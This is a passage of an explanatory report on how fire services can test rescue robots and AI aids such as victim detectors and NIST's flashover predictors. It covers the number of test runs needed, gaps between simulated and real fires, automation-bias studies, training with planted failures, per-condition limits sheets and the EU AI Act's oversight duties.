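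The German Rescue Robotics Center has a 1,300-square-metre hall with courses for drones and ground robots, and an outdoor area with containers and rubble. In the hall, 40 motion-capture cameras track robots through a space 35 metres long, 10 metres wide and 10 metres high. Testers can therefore compare a robot's actual position with the position its software estimated, which an operator who sees only the robot's map cannot do.

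A lane leaves out most of what happens on a mission. In the Center's twice-yearly exercises, a firefighter typically commands two drone units and three ground-robot units for about half an hour after a staged building collapse or industrial accident. Unlike a lane, such an exercise can show that a correct alert never reaches the commander. But it is a poor way to measure a failure rate. If each exercise included three missions, the Center would need almost five years to complete 29, and the scenarios and software would change in the meantime.

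The Center has also tried a format between the two, the DRZ Challenge, at the RoboCup German Open in 2022 and 2023. Teams responded to a staged accident in a chemical laboratory, starting from a command vehicle. Their robots had to get through smoke and debris, open a door, operate a valve and seal a container. Most of the tasks come from NIST's tests, so a team could compare its robot's results in the scenario with its results on the same task in isolation. But as Surmann and colleagues point out, developers operate the robots in rescue competitions, and a firefighter might reach a function's limits much sooner.

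EnRicH, the European Robotics Hackathon, takes robots into an unused nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in Austria for trials with chemical, radiological and other hazards. Because the plant wasn't built for robots, it may expose problems that a purpose-built course would not. In 2019, software for the Center's ground robots combined a 3D map of the ground level with a 3D radiation map, and Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues report that the result won the mapping award. The award shows that the map was the best of those entered, but an operator planning a route would also need to know how accurate its walls and radiation readings were.

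Developers can simulate thousands of runs, including fires too dangerous or expensive to light. But a simulation can only include effects they know about and have modelled, which became a problem for NIST's own fire predictions.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the detector finds the dummy in every one of n runs. If its true reliability were R, the chance of such a perfect series would be R multiplied by itself n times. Testers can claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C once that chance is no more than 1 − C, which requires:

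n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Testers need 29 runs without a failure to show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, and 299 to show 99% reliability. Ten perfect runs at a demonstration show only about 74% reliability at the same confidence.

A plan that allows no failures will also reject many good functions. A detector that finds 95% of dummies has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 runs without a miss. Testers can allow for misses by planning more runs. 46 runs with at most one miss, or 61 with at most two, also show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Testers have to choose the plan in advance, because if they add runs after each miss until the total looks acceptable, their real confidence is lower than they claim.

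It is just as easy to read too much into a small test that includes failures. Two failures in 20 runs give an observed failure rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 32%. If an instructor tells her crew that the function works nine times out of ten, it may still fail almost a third of the time.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that a miss in one run does not make a miss in the next more likely. If the dummy lies in the same place every time, the results mostly show how well the function finds it there. Soot that builds up on the lens makes later runs harder, and a pilot who has learned the layout makes them easier. Testers can reduce these effects by placing the dummy at random, cleaning the lens, shuffling the order of conditions and rotating pilots. They should also count each burn as one run, however many pictures the camera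 took, so 300 images of one burning room count as only one of the 299 required runs.

### Choosing among 81 combinations

Smoke, rubble, light and radio quality, each at three levels, make 81 combinations. Running each combination 29 times takes 2,349 runs. If each run took half an hour, the testing would last nearly 1,175 hours, and adding a fifth condition with three levels would triple that time.

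Testers can drop some combinations immediately. Light makes little difference to a thermal camera, for instance, and a service may never send a robot into certain places. Testers can then rank the rest by how often crews encounter them and how much harm a failure would do.

They can also choose combinations so that every level of each condition meets every level of each other condition at least once. Nine combinations are enough for this:

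| Smoke | Rubble | Light | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Bright | Strong |
| None | Some | Dim | Weak |
| None | Heavy | Dark | Lost |
| Thin | None | Dim | Lost |
| Thin | Some | Dark | Strong |
| Thin | Heavy | Bright | Weak |
| Thick | None | Dark | Weak |
| Thick | Some | Bright | Lost |
| Thick | Heavy | Dim | Strong |

At 29 runs each, this plan takes 261 runs. It includes any pair of conditions that causes trouble, such as thick smoke with a lost radio link, but covers only a third of the possible sets of three. The table never combines thick smoke, heavy rubble and darkness, which could easily occur together in a night-time collapse, so testers should add that combination by hand.

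Alternatively, testers could draw one of the 81 combinations at random for each run. After 29 runs without a failure, they could claim 90% average reliability across all the combinations. But any given combination has a 70% chance of never appearing in those runs, and the function might fail there every time. The average is therefore of little use to an operator facing one of the worst combinations.

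As a practical compromise, testers can run each of the nine combinations a few times to see where the function starts to fail. They can then thicken the smoke in small steps to find the limit, and do most of their runs just short of it. Those are the hardest conditions in which they might tell an operator to rely on the function, so they need the most evidence there.

### Predicting flashover in simulated and real fires

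NIST's work on flashover shows how far results from a simulation can carry over to a burning house. In a flashover, nearly everything combustible in a room ignites at once, and even a fully equipped firefighter rarely survives. A firefighter crawls about 3 metres in 10 seconds, so a 30-second warning gives enough time to crawl about 9 metres, and a 60-second warning about 18.

*Predicting Flashover Occurrence Using Surrogate Temperature Data*, by Fu, Tam and colleagues, describes P-Flash, a 2021 model that predicts flashover from heat detectors in the rooms of a three-bedroom house. The researchers trained and tested it on 5,041 simulated fires, which differed in where the fire started, what burned and which doors and windows were open. Heat detectors fail well before a room reaches flashover, so the researchers simulated this failure by removing each detector's readings once they passed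 250 °C. The model then had to predict flashover from the detectors in the other rooms.

They then tested the model on measurements from 13 real fires that Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, had lit in a house with the same layout. In *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, Tam, Fu and colleagues later tested a second version, P-Flashv2, on the same fires. They had run 110,000 simulations for this version, including more intense, fast-growing fires, and had lowered the detectors' limit to 150 °C. The warning time in the table is how far ahead the model tries to predict.

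| Model | Warning time | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy in real burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Flash | 30 seconds | 81.8% | About 75% |
| P-Flash | 60 seconds | 86.5% | Not tested |
| P-Flashv2 | 30 seconds | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| P-Flashv2 | 60 seconds | 89.5% | 85.6% |

The results by room show the loss of accuracy more clearly than these averages, which make it look modest. Each figure is the share of moments at which the model was right with a 30-second warning time.

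| Fire began in | Model | 30 seconds before flashover | 15 seconds before flashover | No flashover due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (5 burns) | P-Flash | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Living room (5 burns) | P-Flashv2 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Kitchen (4 burns) | P-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kitchen (4 burns) | P-Flashv2 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Bedroom (4 burns) | P-Flash | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Bedroom (4 burns) | P-Flashv2 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

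The 58% comes from Tam and colleagues' counts for individual burns, which fit their overall accuracy. Their summary by room gives 44%.

In the bedroom fires, P-Flash predicted the coming flashover at only one of eight moments. NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* reports that the model's errors in simulation were mostly false alarms, but its errors in the bedroom fires were all missed flashovers. A crew that knew only the simulated results would have expected about the right number of errors in some rooms, but would have wrongly expected most errors in a bedroom to be false alarms.

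The researchers attribute the error to the enclosure effect, in which the heat that builds up around a burning mattress in a small room makes it burn faster. Laboratories had measured how furniture burns in open spaces, so the simulated fires grew too slowly, and temperatures in the real burns rose nearly twice as fast. In two of the four burns, the front door and the bedroom window were open, although NIST describes the fires as burning behind closed doors, so the model's failure may not be limited to closed rooms.

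Fu and colleagues had compared their simulator with two real fires beforehand, and the typical error was only 10 to 30 °C. Those fires came from gas burners with controlled heat output, so the comparison showed that the simulator could calculate how a known fire heats a house, but not whether the simulated mattresses burned like real ones. ASTM's guide to evaluating fire models defines validation as checking a model against the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses", which here included simulating burning furniture.

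P-Flashv2 did much better in the bedrooms. With the 30-second warning time, it made nine errors in 52 predictions, all false alarms. With the 60-second warning time, it missed one bedroom flashover a minute before it happened, but recognised that it was coming 15 seconds later.

Five of the nine false alarms came from kitchens, and four of those five came from two fires that never flashed over. The outside doors and windows were closed, and the fires ran short of oxygen. Tam and colleagues also point out that the burning cabinets were above floor level, while every simulated fire was on the floor. Because the model received no readings above 150 °C, its input did not show the kitchen cooling down.

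Fu and colleagues had described all 13 burns as flashovers. If they counted warnings in these two fires as correct, P-Flash's perfect score on kitchen fires includes some false alarms. Testers evidently need to agree on what happened in a run before they can score a prediction.

The measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a false alarm. In Tam and colleagues' simulated tests with the 30-second warning time, the "no flashover" moments were 45 and 60 seconds before a flashover. A warning 45 seconds ahead therefore counted as an error, though it would be useful to a crew. It lowers the accuracy as much as a warning in a kitchen that never flashes over, which could pull the crew out for nothing. The researchers also used equal numbers of moments with and without a coming flashover in these tests. In a real fire most moments have none, so a crew cannot tell from the accuracy what share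 of warnings would be right.

There were also few burns. P-Flashv2 recognised the coming flashover at all 22 moments with the 30-second warning time, but these came from only 11 fires, with two moments 15 seconds apart in each. Eleven independent successes would support a claim of at least 76% reliability at 95% confidence, and the four bedroom fires alone would support only 47%. New burns would be a stricter test, because the researchers already knew how P-Flash had done on these burns and used them to compare nine versions of the new model.

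Even in the real fires, Tam and colleagues simulated the heat detectors by using temperature sensors near the ceiling and discarding readings above 150 °C. A real detector might give misleading readings just before it fails, and this test could not show how those readings would affect the model.

Later work has mainly extended the models to more buildings. NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* describes FlashNet, a 2022 model that researchers trained and tested on more than 41,000 simulated fires in 17 types of home. Its best accuracy was 92.1%, with 30 seconds' warning. Tam said that burning instrumented buildings was "a must" before anyone used it in real fires. *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that developers can adapt to a new layout with less data. *Machine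 Learning Based Forecasting for Building Fires* (Tam, Fang and Ding, 2026) still describes this research as relying on synthetic data. FlashNet's 92.1% is therefore comparable with P-Flash's 81.8% in simulation, not with its 75% in real burns. A fire service should expect FlashNet to be less accurate in a real house, by an unknown amount.

### What staged tests miss

Like the stress experiments, a staged test can impose a deadline but can't create real fear. Operators may therefore rely on a function differently at a real fire, even if it performs the same.

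In a test, operators also know that there is probably something to find. If half the rooms contain a dummy, a searcher has good reason to doubt a "clear". On a real search, where perhaps one room in a hundred holds a person, she may stop looking after an hour of empty rooms. Testers therefore need many runs with a dummy to measure how many people the detector finds, and long stretches without one to measure whether the operator stays alert. A service that tries to do both with the same 29 runs will probably learn too little about the operator.

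The props also differ from real victims and real smoke. A dummy does not crawl under a bed to escape the heat, and cool artificial smoke may affect a thermal camera less than smoke from a fire.

The hardest gap to close is in the list of test conditions, which may omit some that matter. NIST's researchers varied the burning item, the room, the doors and the windows across more than 100,000 simulated fires, but they always put the fire on the floor. More simulations of the same kind would not have revealed the problem with the wall cabinets. Likewise, a tester who tries all 81 combinations of smoke, rubble, light and radio will learn nothing about a flooded floor or a mirror that reflects the heat of a passing firefighter. A service can set aside some runs for scenes that a crew from another brigade arranges without telling the developers. Those runs may reveal conditions missing from the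 list, though they won't yield a failure rate for any particular condition.

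## How test results reach the operator

Suppose tests show that a detector misses 45% of the people in dense smoke, so a fire service tells its crews to search rooms with dense smoke by hand. An operator can follow this instruction only if she can recognise dense smoke. The testers may have defined it by how much light crossed the room, but she has only a camera picture on a tablet to judge by.

An operator might search ten rooms, each with a person lying in dense smoke, and in three of them mistake the smoke for a thinner kind and accept any "clear" from the detector. If the detector misses 45% of people in dense smoke and hand searches of the other seven rooms find everyone, she would leave an expected 3 × 0.45, or about 1.4, people behind. Without the instruction, she might have accepted every "clear" and left an expected 4.5 behind. Halving the number of times she misjudges the smoke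 would save as many people as halving the detector's miss rate.

Holland and Neyedli found that feedback about errors does not guarantee that people will learn when to expect them. A service can convey its test results to operators through written limits, briefings, practice that includes failures, or rules fixed in advance. All four depend on the operator knowing which of the tested conditions she is in.

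### What experienced signallers understood

People who use the same automation every day for years can learn its limits on the job. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. The system works from the timetable and decides which late train goes first, but it does not show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, disable it on one section of track, or set a route before it does.

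The researchers watched each signaller for 90 minutes, noted his activity every five seconds and then asked him to rate 19 statements about the system. Most sessions ran smoothly, but signallers spent anywhere from 1% to 19% of their time intervening. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

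Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems. But all the signallers agreed that the system performed well in normal running, and they generally thought it performed badly during disruption. A shared belief about the system's competence can't explain why some people intervene more than others, even if it strongly affects everyone.

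The comparison of high and low interveners also involved only 13 people. Across all their comparisons, the researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity and found nine significant differences, where about three could be expected by chance. The signallers rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they understood the system or whether their interventions were right. A signaller who rarely has to intervene may only feel that he understands the system.

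The signallers had learned to rely on the system in normal running and to expect to take over during disruption. A fire service would still want its crews to know when to do each. Responders rarely get five years of daily practice with a robot, so tests have to supply much of what the signallers learned from experience.

### Telling crews about the limits

Written limits and briefings require few resources and can change how people use a detector. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an underwater mine-detection experiment in which people who knew the automated detector's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not. When that rate changed, the uninformed group also changed how readily they reported a mine, while the informed group stayed fairly steady.

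The informed participants may have allowed for the detector's tendency to raise false alarms. That would be sensible, but a steady willingness to report mines doesn't mean people can tell which alarms are false. With the detector that raised more false alarms, participants were worse at telling mines from other objects than they were later without automation. Practice may explain part of that difference.

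*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people about the failure patterns of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and tested whether they could predict which questions it would get wrong. This skill is closer to what a fire crew needs. The participants' predictions improved in ten subjects but got worse in four. A lesson about errors can therefore mislead people if they apply it too widely.

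A fire service could test whether a crew has understood a detector's limits by showing them camera pictures of rooms after the briefing and asking in which ones the detector is likely to miss somebody. If the crew misjudges the rooms with light smoke, they need better examples, even if they can recite the failure rates.

The timing of the briefing may matter too. A warning just before the task helped people in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, but an officer on the way to a fire may not know how much smoke the robot will encounter. Responders can still check written limits after the briefing if they have time.

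### Practising with failures

Even after a warning, people can be unprepared for the first real failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed data from 23 of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. In the first session, which lasted four hours, the students learned to find faults without the aid.

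In the second session, the students trained with the aid. The researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

All of them then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

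| | Warned only | Warned and practised with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The last row gives the rate for all the students together, since the errors were almost equally common in both groups.

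Students who had only received a warning did about as well as the others once they had experienced one miss. They evidently learned from that single failure what they had not learned from the warning. In a burning building, somebody could die because of that first failure, which is a good reason to stage it in training.

Practising with misses did not help the students reject the wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not checked all the relevant readings, but about 20% had checked them all and still followed the aid. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that produced the opposite pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

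The benefit therefore seems specific to the kind of failure people practise. A service that wants searchers to question a "clear" should let them see the detector miss hidden dummies. Practising with false alarms would prepare them for a different error. Commanders who use an assistant that recommends orders need training sessions in which some of its recommendations are wrong.

The test took place on the same day as the training with the aid, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for months. The students also had no visible sign of when the aid would fail, so they could only check more often in general. Training could be more useful to fire crews if an instructor ran the detector on the same dummy in clear air and in smoke, because they would see which conditions require a check.

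### When practice teaches people to reject the function

A drill in which the detector fails half the time may teach a crew that it usually fails. If the detector actually misses only one person in 60 in clear air, the crew will waste time searching rooms by hand. Even in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the group that had practised with misses made about a third more checks while the aid was handling faults correctly. Those checks helped when the aid failed, but a busy operator would have to take time from other work to make them.

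*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested the hypothesis that an exercise in finding an AI system's weaknesses would help people rely on it appropriately. The results did not support it. According to the paper, showing people the weaknesses can anchor them on a low opinion of the system and lead them to rely on it too little, especially if they also overestimate themselves.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which people who believed that automation either works perfectly or not at all lost more trust after errors. High expectations alone did not significantly predict this loss. An instructor may therefore need to spend more time with a searcher who calls the detector useless after one miss than with one who only had high expectations.

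The instructor can avoid teaching blanket distrust by staging failures mainly in the conditions where tests found them and including plenty of correct results elsewhere. She should also tell the crew how often the detector failed in the tests and that the drill contains more failures than they would meet in service. Otherwise, they can't know that she chose the drill's failure rate.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes checking for over-reliance by secretly planting mistakes in AI assistance. People pass if they recognise and reject the mistakes. An organisation can use the results to decide who needs training. A fire service should do this only in exercises, because falsely telling a crew at a real fire that an area is clear could cause them to miss a victim.

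But a searcher who rejects every output would pass such a drill, so the service also has to count how often she rejects correct ones. Suppose she searches all ten smoky rooms in which the detector missed a dummy, but also searches 18 of 20 smoke-free rooms that it correctly reported as clear. She has learned to ignore the detector and needs practice in recognising where it works.

### Rules fixed in advance

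Even a well-trained operator may not check the detector when she has several other jobs to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow or depend on an aid uncritically. Bahner and colleagues found that practice greatly reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it, and left another unchanged, which is compatible with the review's conclusions.

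With a rule such as "search by hand if you can't see the far wall", the operator does not have to estimate a probability while the radio is interrupting her. If acute stress pushes people towards familiar procedures, as Butler and colleagues suggest, crews may also be more likely to follow a rule they have practised than to use a failure rate they once heard in a briefing.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, divides the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. Training mainly addresses the user. A rule is an organisational measure and may need the organisation's support, because an operator will find it hard to order a hand search if her commander praises only fast searches.

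A general reliability threshold is a poor rule for deciding when to switch off a victim detector. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can make performance worse than no aid. But a detector can be right about nearly every room, and so pass that threshold, while missing most victims. A detector that finds only 55% of the people in dense smoke falls below the threshold if reliability is measured by the share of people found, yet its alarms may still save someone.

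Setting rules for each output makes more sense. In dense smoke, the software could stop showing "clear" but keep showing alarms. The rail signallers often made a similar compromise, overriding individual routes while leaving the rest to the automation, and they seldom switched it off altogether.

A fixed rule can't anticipate everything, such as a neighbour who thinks the tenant was at home. The commander should therefore be free to search more thoroughly than the rule requires. If a room is too dangerous to enter, she should record it as unsearched instead of accepting a "clear" that the rule doesn't allow.

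### A limits sheet for a victim detector

A one-page sheet can show the test results and the rule for each condition. In this invented example, testers repeated the 20-second bedroom scan from the earlier test and counted how often the detector missed the heated dummy. The fourth column gives the highest miss rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

| Condition and visible sign | Runs with a dummy | Misses | Miss rate could be up to | What to do after a "clear" |
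|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air: the far wall looks sharp | 60 | 1 | 8% | Move on, unless someone may be inside |
| Light smoke: the far wall is visible but blurred | 60 | 6 | 19% | Scan again from a second position |
| Dense smoke: the far wall is invisible | 20 | 9 | 65% | Ignore it and search by hand, or record the room as unsearched |
| Untested: for example, soot on the lens or a flooded floor | 0 | None | 100% | Treat as dense smoke |

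The sheet would end with an instruction for crews to check every alarm, whatever the smoke conditions. It should also list the robot, camera and software version, because the figures apply only to that combination.

In light smoke, the detector missed 10% of the dummies, but the true rate could be almost twice that. The testers could stop after 20 runs in dense smoke because more runs would hardly have changed the decision. Even if the detector missed only a quarter of the people there, the service would still want a hand search.

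The instruction to scan again in light smoke needs its own test. A second scan is well worth the time if it finds five of the six dummies that the first one missed. If the smoke still hides all six, the second scan takes another 20 seconds and only makes the crew falsely confident.

The visible signs need testing too. The service could show operators recorded pictures from the runs and ask them to choose a row for each. If they put a quarter of the dense-smoke pictures under light smoke, the testers should find a clearer sign or apply the stricter action to both. An operator who can't decide between two rows should use the lower one.

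On the scene, a commander needs only the visible sign and the action to take. The service might print these in large type on the front of a card and put the numbers of test runs and misses on the back for instructors. Commanders should see those numbers in training, since they may otherwise think the instruction to ignore a "clear" is overcautious.

The last row lists untested conditions, such as a flooded floor. Nobody has measured the effect of water, so results from dry rooms are no reason to rely on a "clear" in a flooded one. Without this row, an operator might make the common mistake of assuming that water makes no difference.

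### When the software changes

An update can improve a detector's average performance and still make the sheet wrong. Suppose a new version misses three dummies in light smoke instead of six because its developers made it more sensitive to faint warm shapes. It may also raise many more false alarms in clear air, where crews had learned to act on its alarms at once.

The kind of error a model makes can change between versions, as it did with NIST's flashover models. In the bedroom burns, the errors with a 30-second warning time went from missed flashovers in P-Flash to false alarms in P-Flashv2. A crew that had learned to distrust P-Flash when it gave no warning would have been watching for the wrong error after the update, even though the new version was more accurate. Practice with one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, so the crew might need new training as well as a new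 sheet.

Testers do not have to repeat every burn right away. If they saved the sensor data from the 140 runs in the example, they can run the new software on the same recordings and compare the results row by row. More misses in any row would be a reason to withdraw the old instruction for that condition. A good result would be encouraging, but testers can't use the old recordings to find problems with a new camera or a change in how the robot drives. The new version would also look better than it is if its developers had trained it on those recordings.

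New live runs are then most useful in the conditions where the service wants crews to accept a "clear". Until those runs are complete, the service can keep the old version or treat the new one as untested. The tablet could compare its software version with the one on the sheet and hide the "clear" mark if they differ, so nobody has to remember the version number during an incident.

A service should be equally cautious when it changes the equipment around the software. A new camera or stronger image compression on a weak radio link could put a detector outside the conditions it was tested in, as the low-resolution images from Dekle Beach did with the damage model.

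### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some of this information for high-risk systems. These include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch police, firefighters and medical aid or set their priorities. The cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen and the ambulance ranking in Sweden appear to fit that description. A robot that only searches a building for victims does not, although other parts of the Act or product-safety law may cover it.

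The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that state the tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A limits sheet could give crews much of this information in a usable form. Organisations that deploy such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties take effect later than the Act itself, so a service has to check which date applies to its system.

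The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not be enough. In a study by Bahner and colleagues, most students who had received only a warning still overlooked the aid's first miss.
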